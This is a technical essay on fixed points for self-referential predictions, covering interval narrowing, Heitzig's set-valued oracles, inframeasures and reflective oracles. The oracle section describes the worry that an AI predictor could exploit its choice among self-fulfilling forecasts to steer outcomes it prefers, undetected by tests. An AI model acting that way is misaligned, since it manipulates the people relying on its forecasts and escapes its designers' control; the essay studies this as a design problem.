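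Let g be a continuous map from [0, 1] to itself. It sends each closed interval A to the closed interval g(A), the set of all g(p) for p in A. If A contains B, then g(A) contains g(B), whether g is increasing or decreasing. So reversing a prediction preserves containment, but not the usual order on probabilities. Because [0, 1] is compact, g also preserves the intersections of shrinking families of intervals. These intersections are the directed limits, so the least fixed point theorem applies. The least fixed point is the intersection of [0, 1], g([0, 1]), g(g([0, 1])) and so on. It is the largest interval that g maps onto itself, so it contains every fixed point of g.

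Three programs each predict a copy of themselves, with p as the predicted probability of Heads. The first plays Tails outright half the time and otherwise plays the opposite of the predicted move. The second is a grounded copier that plays Heads outright with probability 0.1. The third always plays the opposite of the predicted move.

| Stage | (1 − p)/2 | 0.1 + 0.9p | 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
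| 1 | [0, 1/2] | [0.1, 1] | [0, 1] |
| 2 | [1/4, 1/2] | [0.19, 1] | [0, 1] |
| 3 | [1/4, 3/8] | [0.271, 1] | [0, 1] |
| Limit | 1/3 | 1 | [0, 1] |

The first map halves the width of the interval at each step, and the second reduces it by a tenth. Repeatedly applying a map that shrinks all distances by at least a fixed proportion always narrows [0, 1] to one point. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) uses the same condition to identify when a prediction that influences its own outcome has only one self-fulfilling value.

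The third map also has only one fixed point, at 1/2, but the interval never narrows. The map swaps 0.3 with 0.7, and 0 with 1, so no number of steps can exclude these values. The least solution is therefore the whole interval from 0 to 1, which rules nothing out. This method can thus fail to find a consistent probability even when there is only one.

With two moves, these calculations are the same as the earlier ones with missing mass. A valuation (h, t) corresponds to the interval [h, 1 − t], which contains every probability of Heads that we could get by distributing the missing mass between the two moves. A valuation moves up exactly when its interval shrinks. For the first program, the chain of valuations is (0, 0), (0, 1/2), (1/4, 1/2), (1/4, 5/8) and so on, which gives the intervals in the table. Only the interpretation changes, since the interval [0, 1] now describes a program that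 does answer, but with unknown probabilities.

With three or more moves, convex sets can express more than missing mass. For example, the distributions in which Rock and Paper are equally likely form a convex set, but missing mass cannot express this set because it only gives lower bounds on the probabilities of individual moves.

Sets also allow a better treatment of ties. In matching pennies, a player's set of best replies is all of [0, 1] when the opponent plays a fair coin, and a single point otherwise. Near the tie, every set of replies lies inside the set at the tie, so the map is continuous from [0, 1] with its usual topology to intervals under reverse inclusion. Kakutani's closed-graph condition expresses the same requirement. But Kakutani's theorem concerns a point that belongs to its own set of replies, whereas the order-based method is used to find a set that the map sends to itself.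 If we start with every pair of mixed strategies in matching pennies, the best replies include every pair of pure moves, and convexity restores all the mixtures, so the method never gets closer to the equilibrium.

### The exchange about Stiennon's agents

The same order came up in the discussion under *My take on higher-order game theory* (Nisan, 2021), Stiennon's post on the hierarchy of agents with beliefs about each other. A commenter had found no obvious way to assign a least fixed distribution to a map from outcomes to distributions. For a map from outcomes to sets of outcomes, one can collect every outcome that belongs to the set it maps to, but this discards too much.

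In the commenter's example, Heads leads to a fair coin toss and Tails always leads to Tails. Heads can follow Heads, so it remains in the set of possible outcomes. But the probability p of Heads halves at every step, and the only distribution that stays the same assigns probability 1 to Tails. Convex sets of distributions handle this case correctly, because repeatedly applying the map p ↦ p/2 shrinks the interval [0, 1] to 0.

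The commenter proposed using convex sets, with A ≤ B when A contains B, and taking the union of all sets S with g(S) = S. Since a union of convex sets need not be convex, it isn't obvious that this union is a fixed point. Stiennon replied that we should weaken the condition to g(S) ≤ S, because the sets that satisfy it have a least element, which is a fixed point.

This is the formula from the Knaster–Tarski theorem. In terms of inclusion, the weaker condition means that g(S) contains S. If several sets satisfy this condition, the smallest convex set containing them all does too. There is therefore a largest such set, which is the least in this order. The argument guarantees a solution, but for two agents that copy each other, that solution is still the set of all distributions. An agent that needs a single distribution also needs a rule for selecting one, such as maximum entropy, the commenter's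 other suggestion.

### An oracle whose answer changes the outcome

A forecaster faces a similar problem when people act on the forecast. Suppose a founder asks an oracle how likely a startup is to succeed, and investors will read the answer. Announcing 0.1 might make 0.1 correct, while announcing 0.8 or 0.9 would make those numbers correct. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* suggests consulting such a predictor only when there is a single desirable fixed point. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities instead.

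Heitzig accepts that an oracle influences events, since people consult it in order to act on its answer, but worries that choosing among several self-fulfilling answers amounts to choosing what happens. A capable AI system could learn to use that choice to bring about outcomes it prefers, even if its designers built it only to make predictions. Heitzig therefore wants a rule, fixed in advance, that leaves the oracle nothing to choose.

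Let f(C) be the probability of the event if the oracle announces the set C, and let f(∅) be the probability if it gives no answer. C should contain f(C), but the set of all probabilities always meets this requirement, and there is usually no smallest set that does. In the startup example, {0.1} and {0.9} both qualify, and choosing between them is the kind of choice Heitzig wants to avoid.

Readers may also narrow the answer down and act on only part of it. Heitzig calls C *strongly self-consistent* if it contains exactly the probabilities that can result when readers act on some subset of C:

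C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

**Theorem (Heitzig).** For every reaction function f, there is a smallest strongly self-consistent set, and it is not empty.

*Proof.* Let F(C) be the right-hand side of the equation. A larger C has more subsets, so F preserves inclusion. The subsets of [0, 1] form a complete lattice, so by the Knaster–Tarski theorem F has a least fixed point. The empty set is a subset of every C, so every fixed point contains f(∅). ∎

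If the answer has no influence, f is constant and the smallest set contains only the ordinary probability. Heitzig orders sets by inclusion and starts from the empty set, so "least" here means smallest. Under reverse inclusion, the least fixed point was the largest set that reproduces itself. That set contained every self-fulfilling probability, but Heitzig's may omit some.

In Heitzig's numerical version of the startup example, the probability of success without an answer is 0.4. The smallest strongly self-consistent set is roughly the interval from 0.10 to 0.26, plus some isolated points up to 0.4. It contains the pessimistic value 0.1 but neither 0.8 nor 0.9. Repeatedly announcing the latest probability, starting from 0.4, leads down to 0.1 because the process never crosses the unstable threshold at 0.8.

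To avoid isolated points, Heitzig also considers a version that allows only closed intervals. Let g(p) be the reaction to announcing the single number p. Assume that g is continuous and never decreases, and that announcing a set never causes a reaction outside the range of reactions to its members. Then the smallest interval runs from f(∅) to the self-fulfilling value that repeated application of g reaches from there. For decreasing maps, we can find the interval by adding reactions until nothing changes. Starting at 0.4, for example, 1 − p adds 0.6, and then maps the interval [0.4, 0.6] to itself. With f(∅) = 0.4, the two methods compare as follows:

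| Reaction to announcing p | Narrowing from [0, 1] | Heitzig's smallest interval |
|---|---|---|
| (1 − p)/2 | 1/3 | [0.3, 0.4] |
| 0.1 + 0.9p | 1 | [0.4, 1] |
| 1 − p | [0, 1] | [0.4, 0.6] |
| p | [0, 1] | 0.4 |

Heitzig's method gives a wider answer in the first two cases because it must include what would happen if readers ignored the oracle. It gives a narrower answer in the last two only because it has a starting point, which the equation g(p) = p does not supply. When every announcement would fulfil itself, as in the last row, the starting point determines the entire answer.

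Building the smallest set in stages can leave out a limit. Suppose f(∅) = 0.4 and readers react only to the least upper bound p of the probabilities in the set, making the probability 0.1 + 0.9p. Starting from the empty set, the stages collect 0.4, 0.46, 0.514 and so on, but their union does not contain the limit, 1. If the oracle announced this union, readers would make the probability 1, which is not in the set. Allowing only closed sets adds the missing limit, and if f is continuous, the closure of the union is then the smallest solution. For intervals, rounding the endpoints outwards to a finite grid makes the calculation stop after finitely many steps, but introduces a small error that a finer grid reduces.

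Heitzig also defines an even-handed variant, the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains f(∅) and every self-fulfilling number. In the startup example, this is the interval from 0.1 to 0.9. The designers must choose between the two variants, and between intervals and more general sets, before anyone asks the oracle a question.

The oracle's own estimates are harder to control. Its answer depends on f(∅) and on reactions to many sets it never announces, but we can test against events only the reaction to the set it does announce. An oracle that misestimated f(∅) could therefore shift its answer without breaking the rule. Heitzig lists how to estimate these untested reactions as an open problem.

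## Worst-case expectations as a domain

A convex set of distributions gives each payoff a worst-case expected value, and these values can replace the set as the basic object. An *inframeasure* uses these values in place of the set, and also allows a payoff that doesn't depend on the outcome. Inframeasures come from infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's theory of agents whose hypotheses need not include the true environment. In 2021 Appel and Kosoy showed that the inframeasures on a suitable domain form a domain of the same kind. A program's type can therefore include worst-case beliefs about programs of that same type. Appel published much of the proof in *Infra-Domain proofs 1*, under the name Diffractor (2021).

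### Measures with an added constant

An *a-measure*, short for "affine measure", is a pair (m, b), where m is a measure and b ≥ 0 is a number. It gives a payoff f the value ∫ f dm + b. On the first definition, an inframeasure is a set Ψ of a-measures, and it gives f the worst of their values:

ψ(f) = inf {∫ f dm + b : (m, b) ∈ Ψ}.

Several sets can produce the same values, so the convention is to use the largest, which is closed and convex.

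The second definition drops the set and keeps only ψ. For payoffs between 0 and 1, an inframeasure is a map ψ from payoffs to [0, 1] that is

- monotone: if f ≤ g, then ψ(f) ≤ ψ(g);
- concave: ψ(pf + (1 − p)g) ≥ pψ(f) + (1 − p)ψ(g) for p between 0 and 1;
- 1-Lipschitz: ψ(f) and ψ(g) differ by no more than the largest difference between f and g.

Concavity holds because f and g may have different worst-case a-measures, while a mixture of the two payoffs is evaluated under only one a-measure at a time. The Lipschitz condition limits the total mass of each measure to one.

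To recover a set from ψ, we take every a-measure whose values are never below those of ψ. On a finite space this always works, since a concave function is the lower envelope of the affine functions above it. On an infinite space ψ must also satisfy a continuity condition. For example, the function ψ that sends each payoff f on the natural numbers to the limit inferior of f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on meets all three conditions but comes from no set of a-measures. The payoff that is 0 up to n and 1 afterwards has value 1 under ψ for every n, but its integral under any finite measure shrinks to 0 as n grows. Any a-measure above ψ therefore has b ≥ 1, so it gives the zero payoff a value of at least 1, while ψ gives it 0. Appel's first proof that the two definitions agree did not account for such cases. A later proof repaired it, and another covers real-valued payoffs on the domains used below.

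The constant b is included to support learning. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an update on an observation that restricts m to the outcomes that remain possible and adds to b the expected payoff from the outcomes just ruled out. The update then rescales the result so that the constant payoffs 0 and 1 again have the values 0 and 1.

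Suppose one third of the balls in an urn are red, and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A player wins 1 if a yellow ball is drawn. Otherwise, the player learns only that the ball is not yellow, and wins 1 by correctly guessing whether it is red or black. Before the draw, planning to guess black guarantees a 2/3 chance of winning, while planning to guess red guarantees only 1/3. But if the player learns that the ball is not yellow and conditions each possible distribution separately, the worst-case probability is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the player abandons the plan to guess black and guesses red.

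The a-measures avoid this reversal. If the urn has no black balls, the update leaves mass 1/3 on red and a constant of 2/3. If it has no yellow balls, the update leaves 1/3 on red, 2/3 on black and a constant of 0. Guessing red is worth min(1, 1/3) = 1/3 and guessing black is worth min(2/3, 2/3) = 2/3, so the player keeps to the plan.

### Greatest lower bounds

One inframeasure lies below another if it gives every payoff an equal or lower value. For the largest sets representing them, this order is reverse inclusion, so more information again means fewer possibilities.

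Any two inframeasures have a greatest lower bound, which gives each payoff the smaller of its two values. Single distributions often have none. On the diamond, for example, no valuation is the greatest lower bound of ½δₐ + ½δ_b and ½δ⊥ + ½δ⊤. As inframeasures, they have the greatest lower bound

ψ(f) = min((f(a) + f(b))/2, (f(⊥) + f(⊤))/2),

which represents not knowing which of the two distributions is correct. Least upper bounds then exist too, whenever there is any upper bound, because we can take the greatest lower bound of all the upper bounds.

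### Which limits a worst case preserves

If payoffs between 0 and 1 converge at every point, their expected values under an ordinary probability distribution converge to the expected value of the limit, by Lebesgue's dominated convergence theorem. The theorem fails for inframeasures, even on the interval [0, 1].

Let Ψ be the set of all probability distributions on [0, 1]. Then ψ(f) is the minimum of f for every continuous f. Let fₙ equal 1 at 0, fall linearly to 0 at 2⁻ⁿ, rise linearly to 1 at 2⁻ⁿ⁺¹, and stay at 1 after that. As n grows, the dip narrows and moves towards 0, and the payoff fₙ(x) tends to 1 for every x in [0, 1].

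| n | Uniform distribution | Point mass at 1/4 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 7/8 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 15/16 | 1 | 0 |
| Limit of the values | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Value of the limit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each distribution escapes the dip eventually, but for every n some other distribution sits at the bottom of it.

Increasing sequences behave better.

**Theorem (monotone convergence).** Let ψ be an inframeasure on a *Polish space*, a complete metric space with a countable dense subset. If lower-semicontinuous payoffs f₁ ≤ f₂ ≤ … converge at every point to f, then ψ(fₙ) converges to ψ(f).

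A payoff is *lower-semicontinuous* if, for every number q, the points where it exceeds q form an open set.

*Proof for payoffs between 0 and 1.* By monotonicity, the limit of the values is at most ψ(f). For the other direction, choose for each n an a-measure (mₙ, bₙ) in Ψ that nearly minimises the value of fₙ. The constants bₙ stay bounded, and the definition of an inframeasure on a Polish space includes a compactness condition, so we can choose these a-measures to have a subsequence that converges to some (m, b) in Ψ. Fix j. From the jth stage on, the payoffs are at least fⱼ, so the limit of the values is at least ∫ fⱼ dm + b. Now let j grow. The ordinary monotone convergence theorem for m shows that the limit is at least ∫ f dm + b, which is at least ψ(f). ∎

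In the dip example, the minimising point masses at 2⁻ⁿ converge to the point mass at 0, where every fₙ equals 1. The proof fails here because the sequence fₙ is not increasing, so a later payoff may be lower than an earlier one at the same point. The compactness condition also matters. On the natural numbers, the payoffs that are 1 up to n and 0 afterwards increase to 1 as n grows, but their worst case over all distributions is 0 for every n.

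The theorem amounts to Scott continuity. The lower-semicontinuous payoffs on X are exactly the continuous maps from X to [0, 1] with the Scott topology, and they form an ordered space, written [X → [0, 1]] as before. A monotone map on this space is Scott-continuous if it preserves the limits of increasing payoffs. The original theory gave values only to continuous payoffs, but Diffractor proves that every lower-semicontinuous payoff with a lower bound is the limit of an increasing sequence of bounded continuous ones. The theorem therefore extends ψ uniquely to all the payoffs that domain theory uses. These include the payoff that is 1 on an open set and 0 elsewhere. If the a-measures are probability distributions with no constants, the value of this payoff is the lowest probability they give the set.

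### The closure theorem

I(X) denotes the set of inframeasures on X, which is a subset of [[X → [0, 1]] → [0, 1]]. Appel wanted a class of domains that would contain I(X). A function space takes its lattice structure from its outputs, here [0, 1], so Appel looked to the lattice-like side of Jung's classification. Complete lattices were too narrow, since the three-point order of moves is not a complete lattice. Appel settled on the bounded-complete domains with a countable basis, which form a Cartesian closed class and allow a computer to describe approximations by finite data.

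The space X must satisfy four conditions:

- Countably many open sets generate all the others by unions.
- X is *locally compact*: each open set around a point contains a compact set that itself contains an open set around the point.
- X is compact. For real-valued payoffs, this ensures that every lower-semicontinuous payoff has a finite lower bound.
- X is *locally hull-compact*, a condition that Appel introduced. Some family of open sets generates the rest, is closed under finite intersections, and assigns to each member U a compact hull that contains U. Larger sets have larger hulls, and the hulls are small enough to serve as the compact sets in the second condition.

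Appel needed the last condition for one step about concavity and left open whether the first three are enough. Every compact Polish space satisfies all four, with closures as hulls, and so does every bounded-complete domain with a countable basis. In such a domain, the hull of the set of points that x approximates consists of everything at or above the greatest lower bound of that set.

**Theorem (Appel).** If X satisfies these conditions, then I(X) is a bounded-complete domain with a countable basis. The class of such domains is therefore closed under I.

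The first half of the proof finds a countable basis for the payoffs. It consists of the step functions that equal a rational number q on an open set U from the countable family and 0 elsewhere, together with their finite maxima. If f(x) > q, local compactness gives an open U and a compact K, with x in U, U inside K, and f above q throughout K. For any directed family of payoffs whose least upper bound is at or above f, each point of K has an open neighborhood on which some member of the family exceeds q. Finitely many of these neighborhoods cover K, so, because the family is directed, one member exceeds q on all of K and lies above the step function. The step function therefore approximates f, and f is the least upper bound of such functions. Since [X → [0, 1]] satisfies the same conditions as X, the argument also works for [[X → [0, 1]] → [0, 1]].

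The second half picks out the inframeasures from the other maps in this space. Diffractor proves that a non-empty subset of a countably based bounded-complete domain with a greatest element is again bounded-complete with a countable basis if it contains the least upper bounds of its directed subsets and the greatest lower bounds of its non-empty subsets. If the subset contains the greatest element, we can send each point of the larger domain to the least member of the subset above it, and this map is automatically Scott-continuous. For example, the best case max(f(Heads), f(Tails)) isn't concave, so it isn't an inframeasure. The map sends it to

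min(1, (1 + f(Heads) + f(Tails))/2),

the lower envelope of two a-measures. One has no mass and a constant of 1, and the other has mass 1/2 on each move and a constant of 1/2.

The pointwise infimum of an infinite family may not be Scott-continuous, in which case it is not the family's greatest lower bound. For example, the pointwise infimum of all the point masses on [0, 1] except the one at 0 sends each payoff to its infimum over x > 0. The payoffs min(nx, 1) each have infimum 0 over x > 0, but they increase to a payoff that is 1 everywhere except at 0, which has infimum 1 over x > 0. The greatest lower bound in I([0, 1]) is instead the minimum over the whole interval, which also includes the point mass at 0.

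A fixed Lipschitz constant is also necessary. For example, the square root is the lower envelope of its tangent lines, each of which is an a-measure on a one-point space, but it is infinitely steep at 0, so it has no Lipschitz constant. The theorem also holds for many narrower classes, including the *crisp* inframeasures, which correspond to closed convex sets of probability distributions with no added constants.

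### Types that contain worst-case beliefs

Inframeasures form a monad. The map that sends f to f(x) represents certainty of x. If ψ describes the first stage of a program and k(x) describes the second stage after outcome x, the whole program sends f to ψ(g), where g(x) = k(x)(f). As with convex sets of distributions, the order of two steps can affect the result.

The construction I is also locally continuous. If maps gᵢ increase to g, then the payoffs f ∘ gᵢ increase to f ∘ g, and ψ preserves that limit. The staged method therefore solves equations such as

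A ≅ [I(A) → I(A)] ⊕ M,

where M is again the three-point order of moves. A strategy in A is a plain move or a rule that takes a worst-case belief about strategies in A and returns another. The moves are still needed if beliefs are crisp, because a one-point space has only one crisp inframeasure and the sequence would never grow.

Appel turned to inframeasures in 2021 because ordinary probability led outside the convenient classes of domains. Chen and colleagues and Xi and colleagues removed that obstacle in 2026. Inframeasures still offer greatest lower bounds, undetermined choice and consistent updating.

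The 2026 results also let both constructions appear in one equation. In an FS-domain with a least element, every intersection of compact upward-closed sets is compact. Each open set therefore has a smallest compact upward-closed set containing it, which can serve as its hull. If the domain has a countable basis, Appel's theorem applies, and the resulting space of inframeasures is again an FS-domain. So the equation A ≅ [V≤1(A) → I(A)] ⊕ M has a solution, in which a rule takes a single valuation on strategies and may leave part of its reply undetermined.

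### Later work on worst-case beliefs

Later work develops related ideas, but none of the work described here uses Appel's recursive types. *A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets* (Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian, 2026) studies *credal sets*, which are closed convex sets of distributions, on spaces whose open sets form a continuous lattice with a countable basis. This condition is close to Appel's first two.

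Appel hoped that programmers could eventually use inframeasures in Haskell, a functional programming language. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) presents a Haskell-based language for convex sets of distributions, but takes a different approach. Programs in this language name each source of undetermined choice, and their types record which sources they use. Independent steps can then be reordered, which the usual monad of convex sets does not allow.

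Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, using finite sets of a-measures. In one experiment, two slot machines paid 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and in "risky" worlds the better machine occasionally cost 1,000. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret, its shortfall from the best policy, was 9.6. A Bayesian agent that expected only 1 per cent to be risky had a median regret of about 610, while one with the correct prior matched the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1 per cent of worlds were risky, caution increased the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret to 39.6, against 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

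They also tested Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box if it expects the agent not to take an open box containing $1. With a predictor of accuracy α, taking only the closed box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α, so taking only the closed box is better when α exceeds 0.55. The agent chose correctly on both sides of this threshold. Because it knew the payoffs and the accuracy, its success came from letting the probabilities depend on its policy, not from worst-case reasoning.

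### What the least belief gives a player

The predictor in that experiment follows a fixed formula, but when two strategies in A hold beliefs about each other, those beliefs must solve a pair of equations, whose least solution may contain no information. The least solution can also change abruptly, as an example of Appel's shows. A map moves every point of a square a fraction 1/n of the way towards the centre. For every n, the least solution is certainty of the centre, but as n grows, the map approaches the identity, whose least solution is complete uncertainty over the square. Heitzig's method can avoid complete uncertainty because it starts from what happens when the oracle gives no answer, but two mutually defined programs have no such starting point.

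A player who is completely uncertain about an opponent can still choose by maximising the worst-case expected payoff. Such a player tosses a fair coin in private in matching pennies and defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both choices guarantee only the minimax payoff. In a game where both players win by matching, two such players toss separate coins and match only half the time.

This way of choosing does not belong to the type, however, for much the same reason that a Scott-continuous best reply cannot toss a coin at a tie. Complete uncertainty lies below both certainty of Heads and certainty of Tails. A rule that answers those two beliefs with Heads and Tails must therefore answer complete uncertainty with something below both moves, and a fair coin is below neither. Appel and Kosoy gave the space of strategies but no procedure for playing two of them against each other, and nobody appears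 to have worked one out since.

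## How reflective oracles answer questions about themselves

The equilibrium of matching pennies is an exact tie, where a Scott-continuous best reply cannot give an answer. A reflective oracle can answer at a tie by tossing a coin with whatever bias makes its own answers correct. Fallenstein and colleagues introduced these oracles to describe agents that treat other agents as an ordinary part of the environment.

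### The definition

A *probabilistic oracle machine* is a program that can toss coins with any rational bias and ask an oracle yes-or-no questions. Each question is whether a given machine M, which may use the same oracle, outputs 1 with probability above a given rational number p from 0 to 1. The oracle may randomise its answer, independently each time, so its response to a question is described by a single number O(M, p), the probability that it answers yes.

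The oracle is *reflective* if, for every M and p:

- it always says yes when M outputs 1 with probability above p;
- it always says no when M outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p.

In all other cases, O(M, p) can be any number from 0 to 1. If M is certain to halt with output 0 or 1, the only such case is when M outputs 1 with probability exactly p. If M may run forever, this happens for a range of p. For example, suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise never halts. The oracle must answer yes for p below 0.5 and no for p above 0.7, but the definition doesn't constrain its answer for p from 0.5 to 0.7.

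*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter version, and "reflective" will mean this version from here on. Each machine has a single cutoff q. The oracle answers yes for every p below q and no for every p above q, and may randomise only at q. In the example, q can be any number from 0.5 to 0.7. By fixing q, the oracle divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs and *completes* the machine's behaviour to a distribution with total mass one.

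A program can find q to any accuracy by asking the oracle about p = 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten questions narrow q to an interval shorter than 1/1000. If p equals q, the oracle may answer randomly, but q is an endpoint of the remaining interval either way. The search never runs M, so two programs can use it on each other without looping.

### Machines that ask about themselves

The *liar* asks the oracle whether the liar will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 1 if the answer is no and 0 if the answer is yes. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, the liar outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

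- If x were below 1/2, the liar would output 1 with probability above 1/2, so the oracle would have to say yes every time. But then x would be 1.
- If x were above 1/2, the liar would output 1 with probability below 1/2, so the oracle would have to say no every time. But then x would be 0.
- If x = 1/2, the liar outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. This is a tie, so the oracle may answer at random.

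Every reflective oracle therefore answers the liar's question with a fair coin. Other machines constrain the oracle differently:

| Machine | Probability of output 1 | Possible values of x |
|---|---|---|
| Liar | 1 − x | 1/2 |
| Asks twice, outputs 0 only if both answers are yes | 1 − x² | 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 |
| Truth-teller, outputs 1 if the answer is yes | x | 0, 1/2 or 1 |

A modified liar machine could avoid the coin toss by checking thresholds on both sides of 1/2. For n = 2, 3, 4 and so on, it queries the oracle at 1/2 + 1/n and outputs 0 if the answer is yes, then queries it at 1/2 − 1/n and outputs 1 if the answer is no. If the machine's cutoff were above 1/2, it would eventually output 0 for certain, which would make the cutoff 0. Similarly, if the cutoff were below 1/2, it would eventually output 1 for certain, which would make the cutoff 1. With a cutoff of exactly 1/2, neither condition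 is ever met and the machine runs forever, which is consistent because the oracle can assign any cutoff to a machine that never halts.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

**Theorem (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano).** There is a reflective oracle.

*Proof.* We treat the contents of a machine's tapes and its current state as part of the machine, so taking one step turns it into another machine. There are countably many such machines.

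The space K consists of pairs of functions with values in [0, 1]. The first function assigns each question (M, p) a probability query(M, p) of a yes answer. The second assigns each machine M a proposed probability eval(M) that it outputs 1. K is a product of countably many copies of [0, 1], so it is convex, and it is compact by Tychonoff's theorem. A sequence in K converges when each coordinate converges.

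*The set-valued map.* Let F send a point (query, eval) to the set of all points (query′, eval′) that satisfy two conditions. First, query′(M, p) is 1 if eval(M) > p, 0 if eval(M) < p, and any number from 0 to 1 if they are equal. Second, eval′(M) depends on what M does in its first step:

| First step of M | eval′(M) |
|---|---|
| Halts with output 1 | 1 |
| Halts with output 0 | 0 |
| Halts with any other output | Any number from 0 to 1 |
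| Becomes N | eval(N) |
| Tosses a coin and becomes N with probability r, otherwise N′ | r·eval(N) + (1 − r)·eval(N′) |
| Asks (L, p) and becomes N on yes, N′ on no | y·eval(N) + (1 − y)·eval(N′), where y = query(L, p) |

Each coordinate of the new point either has one fixed value or can take any value in [0, 1], independently of the other coordinates. So F always gives a non-empty, closed and convex set.

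To show that F has a closed graph, suppose that points converge to (query, eval) and that points chosen from their images under F converge to (query′, eval′). Each rule in the table involves at most three coordinates and is continuous in them, so it still holds in the limit. If eval(M) > p in the limit, then eval(M) > p from some stage on, so query′(M, p) is 1 from that stage on and in the limit. The case eval(M) < p is similar, and if eval(M) = p, there is no condition to check.

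By Ky Fan's extension of Kakutani's theorem, some point (query, eval) belongs to its own image. Use query as the oracle. By induction on the number of steps T, eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within T steps, and at most one minus the probability that it outputs 0 within T steps. Letting T grow shows that eval(M) is a cutoff of the required kind. ∎

Without the freedom at ties, the graph would not be closed, since the answer jumps from no to yes as eval(M) passes p.

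For a finite list of questions, Fallenstein and colleagues give a more elementary proof that uses only the existence of Nash equilibria. The machines on the list must ask only questions that are also on it, and each may ask at most B. With n questions, the proof constructs a game with n(2B + 1) players. Each question (M, p) has a main player, whose probability of playing 1 becomes the oracle's probability of saying yes. This player receives p for playing 0 and, for playing 1, a payoff whose expected value is the probability that M outputs 1.

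A machine that asks the same question twice needs two independent answers, so the game includes copies of each main player. Each copy has an auxiliary opponent. The copy wins if it matches the opponent's move, and the opponent wins if its move matches the main player's and the copy's move doesn't. If the copy played 1 more often than the main player, the opponent would do best to play 0, and the copy would then switch to always playing 0. If the copy played 1 less often, the opponent and the copy would switch to 1 instead. In equilibrium, the copy therefore plays 1 with the same probability as the main player. The machine that asks twice about itself requires a game with five players.

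### Agents that play an equilibrium

Consider a game in which two players each choose 0 or 1, with payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let u₁(a, b) be the first player's payoff when the first plays a and the second plays b. The first player's program, A₁, asks the oracle whether a machine E₁ outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. It plays 1 on a yes and 0 on a no. E₁ works as follows:

1. run the second player's program, A₂, to get a move b;
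2. output 1 with probability (u₁(1, b) − u₁(0, b) + 1)/2, and otherwise output 0.

Averaged over b, the probability that E₁ outputs 1 is above 1/2 exactly when playing 1 has the higher expected payoff. The second player's programs, A₂ and E₂, are built in the same way. The four programs refer to each other but don't loop, because E₁ runs A₂, which queries the oracle once about E₂ and stops.

**Theorem.** The probabilities with which A₁ and A₂ play 1 form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle's answers about E₁ and E₂ at threshold 1/2 meet the reflective condition.

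The proof shows that the reflective condition matches the definition of an equilibrium. Both require each player to choose the better move with certainty when one is strictly better, and allow any probabilities when the moves are equally good. The players' random choices are independent because the oracle's answers are independent.

In matching pennies, with 1 for Heads, E₁ outputs whatever A₂ plays and E₂ outputs the opposite of what A₁ plays. In the game's only equilibrium, each player plays Heads with probability 1/2, so every reflective oracle makes both players do this, and all the randomness comes from the oracle.

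In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, let 1 stand for defection. E₁ outputs 1 with probability 0.7 if the opponent cooperates and 0.6 if the opponent defects, so A₁ always defects. Unlike the proof-searching FairBot, it defects even against an exact copy of itself, because E₁ compares the two moves while holding the opponent's behaviour fixed, as causal decision theory prescribes.

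Conversely, every Nash equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs comes from some reflective oracle. To prove this, we set the oracle's answers about E₁ and E₂ to the equilibrium probabilities. These answers already meet the reflective condition, and they depend on no other answers. Repeating the existence proof with these two answers fixed then gives the rest of the oracle.

Both directions extend to any number of players. A player with more than two moves compares the best move so far with the next one, one question at a time. E₁ also doesn't need a list of players. It can run any program that simulates the world, once with each of the agent's moves, and other agents may be anywhere in that simulation.

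### Computing an oracle in the limit

Kakutani's theorem doesn't give a method for finding the oracle. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) proved that some reflective oracle is *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can print successive guesses for each answer that converge to the right value, although nobody can tell in general how close the current guess is.

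The program lists all the questions and searches a tree of candidate answers. A candidate at level k assigns each of the first k questions a probability of yes that is a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. The program tests the candidate by running each machine in those questions for k steps. When a machine queries the oracle with a question whose candidate answer is v, it receives yes with probability v − 2⁻ᵏ and no with probability 1 − v − 2⁻ᵏ, where negative numbers count as zero. The run stops with the remaining probability, or if the question is not among the first k. The resulting output probabilities are lower bounds, and the program rejects the candidate if these bounds already rule out any of its answers.

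When a candidate passes, the search moves to level k + 1, where each earlier answer may change by at most 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹. If no extension passes, the search backtracks. For the liar, once k is large enough for the machine to finish, only answers within 2⁻ᵏ of 1/2 pass the test:

| Level | Surviving answers to the liar's question |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 |
| 3 | 3/8, 1/2, 5/8 |
| 4 | 7/16, 1/2, 9/16 |

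The tree has an infinite path, because rounding the answers of any reflective oracle gives one. Each level has finitely many candidates, so the search changes its choice at each level only finitely often and settles on a path whose limit is reflective. The proof that the search succeeds still relies on Kakutani's theorem, which is used to show that a reflective oracle exists. Wyeth and colleagues adapt the search to the stricter definition and to machines with more than two outputs.

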